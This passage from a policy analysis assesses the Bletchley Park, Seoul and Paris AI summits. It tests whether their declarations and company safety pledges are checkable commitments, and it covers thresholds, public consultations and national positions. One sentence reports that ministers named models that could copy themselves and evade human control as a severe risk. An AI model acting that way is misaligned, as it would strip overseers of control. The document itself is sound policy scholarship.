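Unions had no seat at the roundtable on AI's effects on society, although it covered civil rights and economic opportunity. With so few places, a host could reasonably leave them out of a discussion about testing whether models could help people make bioweapons, but their absence from this roundtable is harder to justify. Some participants had similar doubts. Van Huffelen wanted unions and workers at future summits, and Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, reported that the question "Whose conversation is this?" came up repeatedly at her roundtable.

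### The outcomes and the five questions

The summit had four main outcomes, counting the policies that companies published just before it. The table applies the test for a checkable commitment to each.

| Outcome | Who? | Will do what? | By when? | Shown by what public evidence? | Checked by whom? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Cooperate more; meet again | 2024, for the next meeting only | None, except the meeting itself | Nobody |
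| Company safety policies | Seven companies | Publish their policies at the host's request | In effect, before the summit | The policies | Nobody official; outside researchers volunteered |
| Understanding on testing | Ten countries, the EU and ten companies | Work together on testing new models | No common date | None required | Nobody |
| Scientific report | The UK, with a named chair | Publish a report on AI capabilities and risks | Before the next summit | The report | Anyone who looks for it |

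In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Ritchie and colleagues call the declaration the first joint commitment on global AI risk by all the leading AI nations. Its promises are weak. The governments "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" and "encourage" developers to offer "context-appropriate transparency" about their plans, but no outsider could prove that a signatory had broken either promise.

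The exception is the next meeting, which the governments expected in 2024. The UK government was more definite in the chair's summary, saying that South Korea would co-host a virtual summit within six months and France would hold one in person after a year. This promise was small, but anyone can check it. By that timetable, the Seoul summit was nearly three weeks late and the Paris summit about three months late.

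The understanding on testing came out of Sunak's smaller meeting on the second day. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement, the participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating to test the next generation of models. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in their own testing capacity and "plan to collaborate" with each other. No named company promises in the statement to hand over a model before releasing it. The British government made much stronger claims in the chair's summary of the same day, writing that the countries and companies had agreed to "state-led testing of the next generation of models" before release, and that companies would support independent evaluation of their next models.

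Anyone later accusing a company of breaking its promise would have had to choose between these two versions, and the companies' names are on the weaker one. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark later said that the company gave British government testers access to its model, but the statement had not required this. Britain made the most definite commitment in the text, which was to have a testing process ready for the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024.

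The companies' safety policies came closer to passing the test. Donelan had asked for them in September, and the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists nine areas that the request covered. The government published 42 recommended practices on the same day the policies appeared, which gave outsiders something to compare the policies with. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues made this comparison for six of the seven companies in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. A group of 15 researchers gave each policy two points for every practice it clearly met and one for every practice it might meet. Anthropic scored highest with 82% and Meta lowest with 48%.

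These scores measure only what the companies wrote, but they are more informative than anything outsiders could say about the declaration. The reviewers found, for instance, that only Anthropic had published a policy for managing the risks of increasingly capable models. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were still preparing theirs, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's. All six companies met the practice of conducting safety research, which suggested to the reviewers that the government had worded it too loosely.

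The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit concerned with catastrophic AI risk, was harsher. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), MIRI judged none of the policies "close to adequate" and criticised the government for not asking for independent risk assessments. A company that fell short faced no penalty beyond bad publicity. In *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the UK government described its recommended practices as a point of reference rather than policy that companies had to follow.

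The scientific report did best on the five questions. Britain commissioned it from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning Canadian computer scientist. *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, by Gill, says it was due before the next summit. Britain could deliver most of this by itself. Other governments only had to support the idea and nominate experts to an advisory panel, so nobody had much reason to insist on vaguer wording.

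### How China and the United States came to endorse the same text

The strongest argument for the small format is that China and the United States both endorsed the declaration. An invitation list let the hosts bring together governments that did not meet in the usual international groups. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, nine of the countries present, including China, did not belong to the G7, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) or the Global Partnership on AI.

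Holding separate sessions also helped, because China could endorse general principles on the first day and a smaller group could agree on testing the next day without China. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said in advance that some sessions were for "like-minded countries" and that it might not be appropriate for China to join them. If everyone had had to agree on a single text, Britain would probably have had to give up either China's signature or the testing plan.

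The closed roundtables probably contributed much less. Governments agreed the declaration on the first day, which left hardly any time to negotiate it there, and British officials had been talking to other countries since early September. The text was also easy to accept because it let each country regulate according to its "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

Some other explanations have little to do with the summit's format. Alarm about AI was high in 2023. A public letter in March had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in May the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. President Biden issued an executive order on AI at about the time of the summit, so the United States was already moving in this direction. The summit was also the first of its kind,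 so governments deciding whether to attend had no past failures to point to and risked missing the start of something important.

Sunak's personal effort surely mattered too. Some members of his own party opposed inviting China, and his team did not know whether China would accept. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* reported that he defended the invitation by saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Gill, writing for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, noted that key delegates confirmed very late and judged the results to be at the upper end of what had seemed plausible two weeks earlier.

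China's later decisions make it hard to give the small format most of the credit for its signature at Bletchley Park. Ritchie and colleagues report that China did not sign the Seoul declaration six months later, although the guest list was much the same and Britain was again a host. China then signed the Paris statement, at a far larger meeting. A small summit was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for China's signature. Fading novelty and alarm might explain why China didn't sign in Seoul, but not why it signed in Paris. Inviting China and asking little of it probably mattered more than the size of the meeting.

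### The institutes and the scientific report

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit to test advanced models and research their risks, converting an existing government taskforce with £100 million in funding. The United States announced its own institute the same week. Velasco notes in *The AI Summit Series* that governments announced the first institutes before the summit began, so delegates can't have come up with the idea there. The summit more likely gave both governments a deadline for having something to announce.

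Both institutes survived a change of government, but their missions changed. At Bletchley Park, Britain promised that its institute would look at everything from "social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute. It would now concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias. That June, the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main contact for voluntary testing. The Bletchley texts did not commit either government to keeping the original mission.

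The scientific report has changed less. Bengio's team released an interim version for the Seoul summit, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), drew on more than 100 experts. Governments can nominate members of its advisory panel, but the panel gives only technical feedback and the writers have full discretion over the content. The report contains no policy recommendations, which presumably makes it easier for rival governments to support.

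Staff at the British institute and at Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run the report's secretariat, so the report, unlike the summits, has a standing office. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts for the 2026 edition. The report's list of them, which may be incomplete, includes China but not the United States.

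## Seoul, 2024: company pledges with a deadline

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first evening, President Yoon Suk Yeol and Rishi Sunak chaired an online session for leaders. Ministers met in person in Seoul the next day to discuss safety and then what the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) programme called "sustainability and resilience", which included AI's energy use and its effects on jobs. South Korea's foreign ministry ran a separate AI Global Forum at the same site that day. The Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development* reported speeches there by the computer scientist Andrew Ng and the founder of the robot maker Boston Dynamics.

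### What outsiders could see

The technology news site DIGIT described the plan for the summit as a mix of closed-door discussions and public sessions. A reporter at the summit wrote in The Guardian's *TechScape* (2024) that it produced six agreements in less than 24 hours, and that these were largely settled before delegates arrived.

It is also hard to establish exactly who took part. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) list of participants has 20 governments, although 30 were expected according to the programme and 27 signed the ministers' statement. It also omits Inflection AI and China's Zhipu, two of the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Either the list is incomplete or some signatories didn't send anyone. The list includes nine academic and civil society bodies, compared with 46 at Bletchley Park. IFOW's *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit* (2024),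 by a researcher at a British institute that studies work, reports that companies sent legal representatives rather than chief executives.

The programme did not name the participants who would report to the leaders' session on their Bletchley commitments. Four developers had reportedly agreed at Bletchley Park to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, and Politico reported in April 2024 that three had not yet done so. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough given this, and a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit*).

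### What the companies signed

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments consist of an opening statement and eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Under the first outcome, on managing risk, a company commits to assessing a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training (paragraph I). It must set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how it chose them (II). It must also describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds (III) and what it will do if a model reaches one (IV). Paragraph IV contains the document's boldest promise, which is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risks below the thresholds. The company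 also promises to keep investing in its ability to carry out these steps (V).

Under the second outcome, on governance, the company assigns roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" to the work (VI). Under the third, on openness, it reports publicly on how it is carrying out the earlier paragraphs, with some exceptions (VII), and explains what part outsiders play in assessing its models and conduct (VIII).

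Every pledge applies to each company on the list ("Who?"), which is a clear improvement on the vague collective promises at Bletchley Park, but nobody checks whether the companies comply ("Checked by whom?"). The answers to the other three of the five questions for a checkable commitment vary from pledge to pledge.

| Clause | Will do what? | By when? | Shown by what public evidence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
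| Opening statement | Publish a safety framework focused on severe risks | The summit in France | The framework |
| I | Assess risks throughout a model's life | Before release; earlier "as appropriate" | Whatever the company reports under VII |
| II | Set and explain thresholds for intolerable risk | No separate date | The thresholds, if the framework includes them |
| III–IV | Keep risks below the thresholds, or stop | When a model reaches a threshold | A description of the process, but not necessarily the test results |
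| V–VI | Invest, assign roles and provide resources | No date | Whatever the company reports under VII |
| VII | Report publicly on I–VI | No date | Whatever the company thinks it can safely and reasonably release |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" | No date | The explanation |

Anyone could check the promise in the opening statement by looking at whether each company had a framework on its website on the first day of the French summit. What counts as a framework was open to some argument. IBM, for example, summarised its existing AI governance practices, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did not include the summary in its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But such cases are marginal, and outsiders can read the document and judge for themselves.

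Paragraph VIII is nearly as easy to check but requires much less, because a company that lets no outsider examine its models can comply by saying so.

### Where the wording leaves room for dispute

Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented company from the earlier example, promises not to release any model that gives "significant help" to a novice trying to make a dangerous virus. It runs a test in which novices using the internet get 30% of the steps right, and novices who also have the model get 40%. Larkfield calls the difference modest and releases the model, but a critic calls the difference significant. Both could be sincere, and nothing in the Seoul text would determine which of them is right.

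A precise threshold would help. If Larkfield had promised not to release a model that raised the score by eight percentage points or more, the same result would clearly have ruled out release. But outsiders would still need to see the result, and paragraph VII lets a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it is commercially sensitive and the harm from disclosure would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. Both exceptions are reasonable in principle, since nobody should publish instructions for making a virus, but the company decides when they apply. Under the text, companies should still share the withheld details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, but again only "as appropriate".

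Companies' existing frameworks already had this problem. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reviewed criticisms of them, including that observers could reasonably disagree about what OpenAI meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons of mass destruction. Before the Bletchley Park summit, the British government had recommended stricter thresholds, defined so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. The Seoul text has only a footnote that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", without specifying who should be able to do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a later review of 12 published frameworks, found their commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether companies had kept them.

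The promise to stop has two further weaknesses. First, a company may change its approach as the science develops, provided that it publishes the change and its reasons. This makes sense for a young field, but it could also let a company raise a threshold that its model is about to cross. Outsiders could at least see the change by comparing the old and new frameworks. Second, the definition of frontier AI covers only models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A company that falls slightly behind its competitors could argue that most of the document no longer applies to its models, even if they are dangerous.

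So outsiders could most easily check a fairly modest promise, and could hardly check the one that could cost a company billions. Commitments I–VI might still influence what companies do internally. An employee who wants to delay a release can point to a public promise, and a company that has written down a threshold may find it embarrassing to ignore. But outsiders would probably learn of a breach only if somebody leaked it.

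The hosts also did not assign anyone to check whether the companies kept their pledges. The signatories came from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, and it is hard to imagine all of them accepting a British or Korean inspector. But the hosts could have asked for much less, without needing access to any company's secrets, such as a public list on the summit's opening day in France showing which signatories had published their safety frameworks.

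### The other company pledge

Fourteen companies signed a second document, the Seoul AI Business Pledge, at the Global Forum on 22 May. Six were South Korean, and eight had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The Guardian's reporter guessed that South Korea wanted a larger role for its own technology sector, from which only Samsung and Naver had signed the Commitments.

The business pledge fails almost every part of the test. The *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), as reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, sets no deadline and doesn't require companies to publish anything. Signatories commit to "sustaining our investment in developing state-of-the-art AI models", which they already had strong commercial reasons to do. They also promise to "endeavor to implement appropriate safeguards" to respect applicable law.

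We can learn more about format by comparing these two pledges than by comparing one summit with another. Eight companies signed both within two days, at the same event and in the same political climate, yet only one pledge committed them to publishing a document by a deadline. What the drafters asked for can explain this difference, but the size of the meeting and the openness of its sessions can't.

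### What governments promised, and who stayed out

Governments asked less of themselves than of the companies. The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a declaration that only "note[s]" the company commitments. They also declared a "shared ambition" to develop an international network for AI safety science, building on institutes like those Britain and the United States had founded. The full texts are in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

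By the five questions, this network was a weak promise, with no date and no required evidence. Yet it held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. CSIS noted that Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced their own institutes by the time of the summit. The vague wording did little harm, probably because several governments already wanted to cooperate and were creating agencies with staff to do it.

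The ministers' statement the next day had more signatories (27 countries and the EU) and a more ambitious subject. Ministers planned to identify thresholds at which the risks from frontier AI would be severe without safeguards. Their examples of what to look for included models that could help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could copy themselves and evade human control. In its closing announcement, the UK government presented this as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds".

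The statement itself is worded more cautiously. The ministers would work with companies, researchers and civil society "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. The statement gives a rough date, but it does not make any particular government responsible for drafting proposals or require anyone to publish them. A government could produce no proposals and still have kept to the statement. The statement that governments signed in Paris nine months later contained no such thresholds.

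Common thresholds would also have let outsiders compare the limits that companies set under their pledge, and made it harder for a company to choose a convenient one. The ministers also recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations", which might have provided the outside check that the pledge lacked, but they did not promise to carry out or commission any evaluations.

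China attended the ministers' meeting in person but, for reasons that are not public, was the only government on the published list of participants that did not sign the statement. It is also absent from the leaders' declaration, but the hosts had not invited it to that session, according to The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024). The ministers' statement is therefore better evidence that China was willing to attend but not to endorse the result.

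Most Chinese companies did not sign either. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed. Tencent attended without signing. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of commitments with similar language on testing and transparency. The main difference was that the Seoul text centred on thresholds that a company must not cross. Singer suggests that these thresholds may have seemed too restrictive while the Chinese government was trying to show its support for AI.

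The Seoul list grew from 16 companies to 20 on 7 February 2025, when the British government added Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, noticed the change in an updated government document. The Paris summit opened three days later, so the new companies had almost no time to meet the deadline unless they had already prepared.

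### How the next summit became a deadline

The Guardian's reporter thought the Seoul summit helped produce the agreements by providing "a hard deadline and a stage". Governments and companies had to finish negotiating before the leaders met, and could then announce the result to the world's press. The hosts used the French summit as the deadline and stage for the next step, publication.

A fixed meeting date can press a company to finish its safety framework. Writing one takes time from researchers, lawyers and executives, who always have more urgent work. A public date gives the staff responsible a reason to insist that it gets done. As the date approaches, each competitor that publishes makes the remaining companies more conspicuous. Executives who attend must also expect questions. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection AI, said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning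 North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* announcement that he looked forward to discussing the company's framework in France.

The UK AI Safety Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, also planned a conference near San Francisco for 21–22 November 2024, as part of the "Road to France". About 100 people would attend by invitation, including experts from the signatories, to discuss how to design and apply the frameworks. The conference gave companies a chance to learn from each other and reminded them of the deadline, which was less than three months away.

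Britain and South Korea set the deadline, but France would run the summit where it fell, and French officials had already told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics. The text also set no second date, so companies would not face the same pressure to update their frameworks or follow them. Eight of the 20 companies failed to publish a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Inflection AI was among those missing from METR's index.

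### Companies writing their own standard

South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, described the commitments as "established by global AI companies in collaboration with the governments" of the two host countries. Ritchie and colleagues add that the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. The other 13 signatories therefore had more to do than these three, which had promised to publish something they had already published. For them, the pledge was another example of the shallow-promise problem.

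Francine Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told The Guardian that it was "problematic" for companies to determine what is safe and then choose voluntarily what to do about it. Her criticism applies both to the common text, which the companies helped to write, and to the thresholds, which each company would set for itself. The second problem seems more serious to me.

 

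There are reasonable arguments for involving the companies. In 2024 few people outside them had written such a framework, and a voluntary pledge needs their consent anyway. A standard based on the leading companies' existing practice could also bring slower companies up to that level. But it is unlikely to require much more of the leading companies, which build many of the most capable models.

Some supporters saw the pledge as preparation for laws. Bengio welcomed it but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said it helped lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". A legislature could add the inspector and penalties that the Seoul text lacked, but would also have to decide whether to keep the companies' exceptions.

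## Paris, 2025: open consultation, working groups and panels

France hosted the third summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It dropped almost every feature of the Bletchley Park format. The agenda had five themes instead of one, the guest list was several times longer, and thousands of people gave their views in the months beforehand. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy, called the event "unprecedented in its inclusiveness" in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*.

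### Who could enter which part

A steering committee met five times before the summit. Its members came from about 40 countries and international institutions, as well as from universities, companies and civil society. It gave general guidance to five working groups on public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The organisers published the groups' membership on the summit's website, so outsiders could at least see who was advising on each topic.

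| Part | When | Who could take part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working groups | From summer 2024 | More than 700 people from governments, companies, research and civil society |
| Online consultation | September to December 2024 | Anyone, with a separate track for experts |
| Science conference | 6–7 February | Researchers, including Nobel laureates |
| Cultural weekend | 8–9 February | The general public |
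| Forum at the Grand Palais | 10 February | Invited guests from government, business, civil society, research, the arts and the media |
| Dinner at the Élysée Palace | 10 February | Macron's fellow leaders and a few prominent people in AI |
| Leaders' session | 11 February | Heads of state and government, with selected guests |
| Business Day at Station F, a start-up campus | 11 February | Companies, investors and banks |
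| About 100 side events | Over roughly ten days | Up to each organiser |

The public could join the online consultation and the cultural weekend, but neither was closely connected to the decisions. The summit itself required an invitation. According to a French government note that IEU Monitoring (2025) reproduced, the organisers chose guests "in recognition of their commitment to the action promoted by the Summit". That sounds like a preference for people who already agreed with the host. People without an invitation could watch some of the panels, such as those that Project Syndicate's *AI Action Summit* page advertised as a live broadcast.

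Konstantinos Komaitis, in DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025), wrote that civil society groups had found it extremely difficult to get tickets, and that governments did not deal directly with other participants on the first day and met behind closed doors on the second. The organisers had promised a leaders' session with guests from companies and civil society. These accounts could both be accurate, because leaders gave speeches that the press reported in detail, while any bargaining took place elsewhere. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, who attended as delegates, thought the important conversations took place outside the summit. They complained in *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* that industry and governments were setting the terms of the AI race privately.

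### What the public asked for

Make.org, a French platform for online consultations, asked the public a single question, which is also the title of the report on the results: *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024). Between 16 September and 4 November 2024, 11,661 people took part, submitting 575 proposals and casting 121,325 votes. The organisers accepted 502 proposals. They classed a proposal as popular if more than 60% of its votes were in favour, and as controversial if it had less support and more than 15% of its votes were against. After removing borderline cases and merging similar proposals, they had 15 popular ideas and nine controversial ones.

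Several popular ideas were about controlling AI. One, which combined 34 proposals, was to monitor AI's expansion and keep it under human control. Another included producing reports on AI like those of the UN's climate panel. A complete ban on AI was among the controversial ideas. The participants were volunteers, and most were probably French, since the organisers compared them with the French population. Their answers are therefore poor evidence of world opinion, but the summit's organisers had them three months before the leaders met.

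The Future Society, a non-profit, ran a parallel consultation with more than 200 experts from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations, which it describes in *Citizens and Experts Unite*. In December the organisers of both consultations presented five shared priorities, each with two proposals, which they list in *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*. The table compares these ten proposals with the statement that governments endorsed in Paris and the main initiatives launched alongside it.

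| Proposal | Closest result in Paris | Match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International scientific panel on AI risks | Governments reaffirmed a UN panel they had already agreed to create | Partial |
| New ways for civil society and poorer countries to take part | Governments recognised the need for inclusive dialogue | None |
| Report card on companies' commitments | Governments "note" the commitments | None |
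| Clear thresholds for oversight of AI | Nothing | None |
| Global initiative on AI education | Nothing beyond a mention of training | None |
| Task force on disruption to jobs | A network of observatories to study AI and work | Partial |
| Leaderboard of models' environmental performance | An observatory on AI's energy use | Partial |
| Mandatory, auditable efficiency standards | A voluntary coalition | None |
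| Shared AI resources for public use | A foundation for public interest AI | Clear |
| Global charter for public interest AI | A charter that a small group of countries endorsed | Partial |

By this count, one proposal had a clear match, four had a partial match and five had none. The score is 10% if only clear matches count, 30% if partial matches get half credit and 50% if they get full credit. Any single percentage for how well the summit followed its consultation therefore depends heavily on how the scorer treats partial matches. It also gives a leaderboard the same weight as thresholds for oversight, though most people would consider the thresholds more important.

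A match also doesn't prove that the consultation had any influence. The working group on public interest AI had been meeting since June 2024, three months before the public consultation opened, so the foundation almost certainly wasn't the public's idea. The case for influence is a little better for the energy observatory. Nick Moës, who ran The Future Society, told the newsletter Transformer that it was in line with recommendations from the consultation. But the French organisers were already keen on sustainable AI and could have chosen the observatory anyway.

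Three of the five proposals with no match would have put pressure on AI companies: the report card, the oversight thresholds and the mandatory standards. The organisers had promised something similar to the report card, writing in the press kit that the summit would be an opportunity to "take stock of existing voluntary safety and security commitments" by leading companies. Instead, participating organisations hastily arranged presentations of company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

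The organisers of the consultation had said they would analyse the answers and pass them to the working groups, but had not promised to reply to individual proposals or explain why the summit rejected them. Bouverot's reply would have suited almost any set of answers. She thanked the participants and said she was glad that they were "calling us to action because it is the aim of the Summit".

### How the statement took shape

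Outsiders first saw the main text through a leak. The draft in Transformer's *Leaked* is dated 30 January, and the final statement is almost identical, so the panels on 10 February had practically no effect on the wording. The leak gave critics about a week to respond, and their responses were harsh. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes". The French government did not respond to the newsletter's request for comment.

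The working groups also seem to have had little influence on the text, although the press kit describes them as jointly responsible for building the summit's outcomes. Komaitis wrote that only governments had contributed to the text, and the drafts' treatment of the governance group's work supports this view. The group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. It spent seven months mapping AI governance, according to its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. The copy that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February has only one sentence about this work: "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance." That sentence is in neither the leaked draft nor the final statement, and the co-chairs had to publish their account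 separately. Perhaps the drafters added the sentence and then removed it, or perhaps the Council was working from an older copy.

The United States did not give an official reason for refusing to endorse the statement. During the summit, The Times reported that American officials had set three conditions: the text was not to mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. RUSI's commentary repeats this report, which is hard to confirm independently. If the report is accurate, France met only the first condition, since the final statement refers to both the UN and the environment.

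The draft of 30 January did not mention existential risk either, so the American conditions probably don't explain its absence. Donald Trump had taken office ten days before that draft, and the French might already have been trying to accommodate his administration. But they probably didn't need persuading, since Bouverot had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

Britain gave several explanations, objecting both to what the statement left out and to what it contained. A government spokesperson said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security, Law Gazette reported. On the day, the minister responsible said Britain "didn't quite agree with" parts of it, according to MLex's *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*. In a letter to another member of the House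 of Lords that July, Twycross (2025), a British minister, returned to the spokesperson's explanation and added that Britain had agreed with much of the text.

The complaint about missing content is plausible, since Britain had pushed for shared risk thresholds in Seoul and the Paris summit produced none. Britain may also have wanted to avoid siding with Europe against Washington. Before the summit, Bradley had suggested that Britain should strongly consider refusing to sign if the Americans refused. No minister gave this as a reason, and the public evidence does not show whether it was one.

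Reports also differ on how many governments endorsed the statement. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) gives a count of 58 from the day itself, while HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64, including the Vatican. Climate Action gives the most detailed count, with 63 signatories: 61 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The count from the day itself is probably lower because some governments joined late. Even 58 is about twice the number that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

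### Initiatives with their own members

The working groups had more success with projects that did not need the consent of 60 governments. Like the gift baskets at the nuclear summits, these projects were open to whoever wanted to join. Twycross pointed out that Britain, for instance, refused to sign the main statement but signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

Outside experts could also influence the details. One side agreement was a pledge on AI at work, in which companies promised to invest in training and protect workers' privacy. Partnership on AI reported that its guidelines had informed the pledge, including the protection of people who label and clean training data. The organisation was describing its own influence, and its representative sat on the steering committee. But the claim is specific, and it is believable that an expert group with a ready-made text can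 have more influence than thousands of people voting on ideas.

The five questions for a checkable commitment give mixed results for the main outcomes.

| Outcome | Who? | Will do what? | By when? | Shown by what public evidence? | Checked by whom? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris statement | 61 countries and two regional bodies | Mostly "recognize", "underline" and "note"; start a UN dialogue and scientific panel | No date | The UN bodies, once they exist | Nobody |
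| Current AI, the public interest foundation | Its founding members | Fund open datasets, smaller models and accountability work | No date in the statement | Grants and what they pay for | Nobody named in the statement |
| Coalition on sustainable AI | Countries, international organisations and companies | Cooperate on AI's environmental impact | No common date | None required in the statement | Nobody named in the statement |
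| Investment announcements | Private investors and the European Commission | Invest €109 billion in France and €200 billion across Europe | "Next few years" for France | Data centres and other projects | Nobody at the summit |

The statement's most definite promise was the UN dialogue and panel, which governments had already agreed to in the UN's Global Digital Compact in September 2024. So by the shallow-promise test, Paris added little, although the UN later created both. For follow-up, the statement lists four events later in 2025, including a summit in Kigali and the World AI Conference in China. The governments did not make any of these events responsible for checking what signatories had done.

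The energy observatory was more successful. The head of the International Energy Agency (IEA) announced in Paris that the observatory would launch on 10 April 2025, as Climate Action reported. The IEA kept this promise, which was small and had a named organisation, a date and a visible result. The IEA didn't need anyone else's permission, and neither did Britain when it commissioned the scientific report at Bletchley Park.

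Partnership on AI reports that Current AI started with an endowment of $400 million, and techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* lists Kenya, Germany and Chile among its founding members. The money makes it the most substantial product of the working groups. But the statement sets no target for the number of datasets or tools Current AI should fund, so the foundation could spend everything it has without anyone being able to say whether it had met its goal.

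The sustainability coalition launched with 11 countries, five international organisations and 37 companies, according to an encyclopedia article, *AI Action Summit*. Digital Watch's *Smaller Footprint Bigger Impact Building Sustainable AI for the Future* describes the later launch of a global competition to build compressed models that use less energy. In 2026 the French Directorate General for Enterprise published a G7 overview of ways to measure AI's use of energy and resources. Many of these methods are voluntary, whereas participants in the consultation had asked for mandatory standards. The coalition may have helped bring about some of this work, but officials, companies and standards bodies had their own reasons for doing it.

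The investment figures were the largest of the week and had the least to do with the working groups. According to CSIS, the European total combined €150 billion from a private initiative of more than 60 companies and investors with €50 billion from the European Commission. Investors may have waited for the summit to announce data centres they would have built anyway, so the total is weak evidence of how much investment the summit caused.

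### Did the wider format push safety out?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked on the review of company policies published around the Bletchley Park summit, attended the Paris summit and was dismayed. In the RUSI commentary, he wrote that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised", and that the organisers had relegated discussion of the *International AI Safety Report* to a back room. He wanted a separate, narrower process for security risks. According to CSIS, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged countries not to sign the statement.

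Others approved of the change of subject. Three Oxford academics, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, welcomed the move away from a focus on existential threats in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, although, as their title indicates, they also criticised the summit. Participants who spoke to Computer Weekly for its *AI Action Summit review* broadly agreed that there was more room for competing visions of AI, though with no guarantee that these would prevail. There was also a real gap in representation. By the French organisers' count, only seven countries took part in all the main international AI initiatives, and 119 took part in none. Those 119 had good reason to prefer Paris to Bletchley Park, even if the Paris statement was weaker.

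The wider participation and the new agenda can be considered separately, though both sides tend to treat them as one thing. The people France added to the process wanted more on safety than its leaders eventually endorsed, which suggests they did not push safety off the agenda. The public consultation produced a popular demand for human control of AI, and the joint priorities included oversight thresholds and a report card for companies. About 50 civil society organisations were in the working group on trust, whose remit included serious risks from malicious use.

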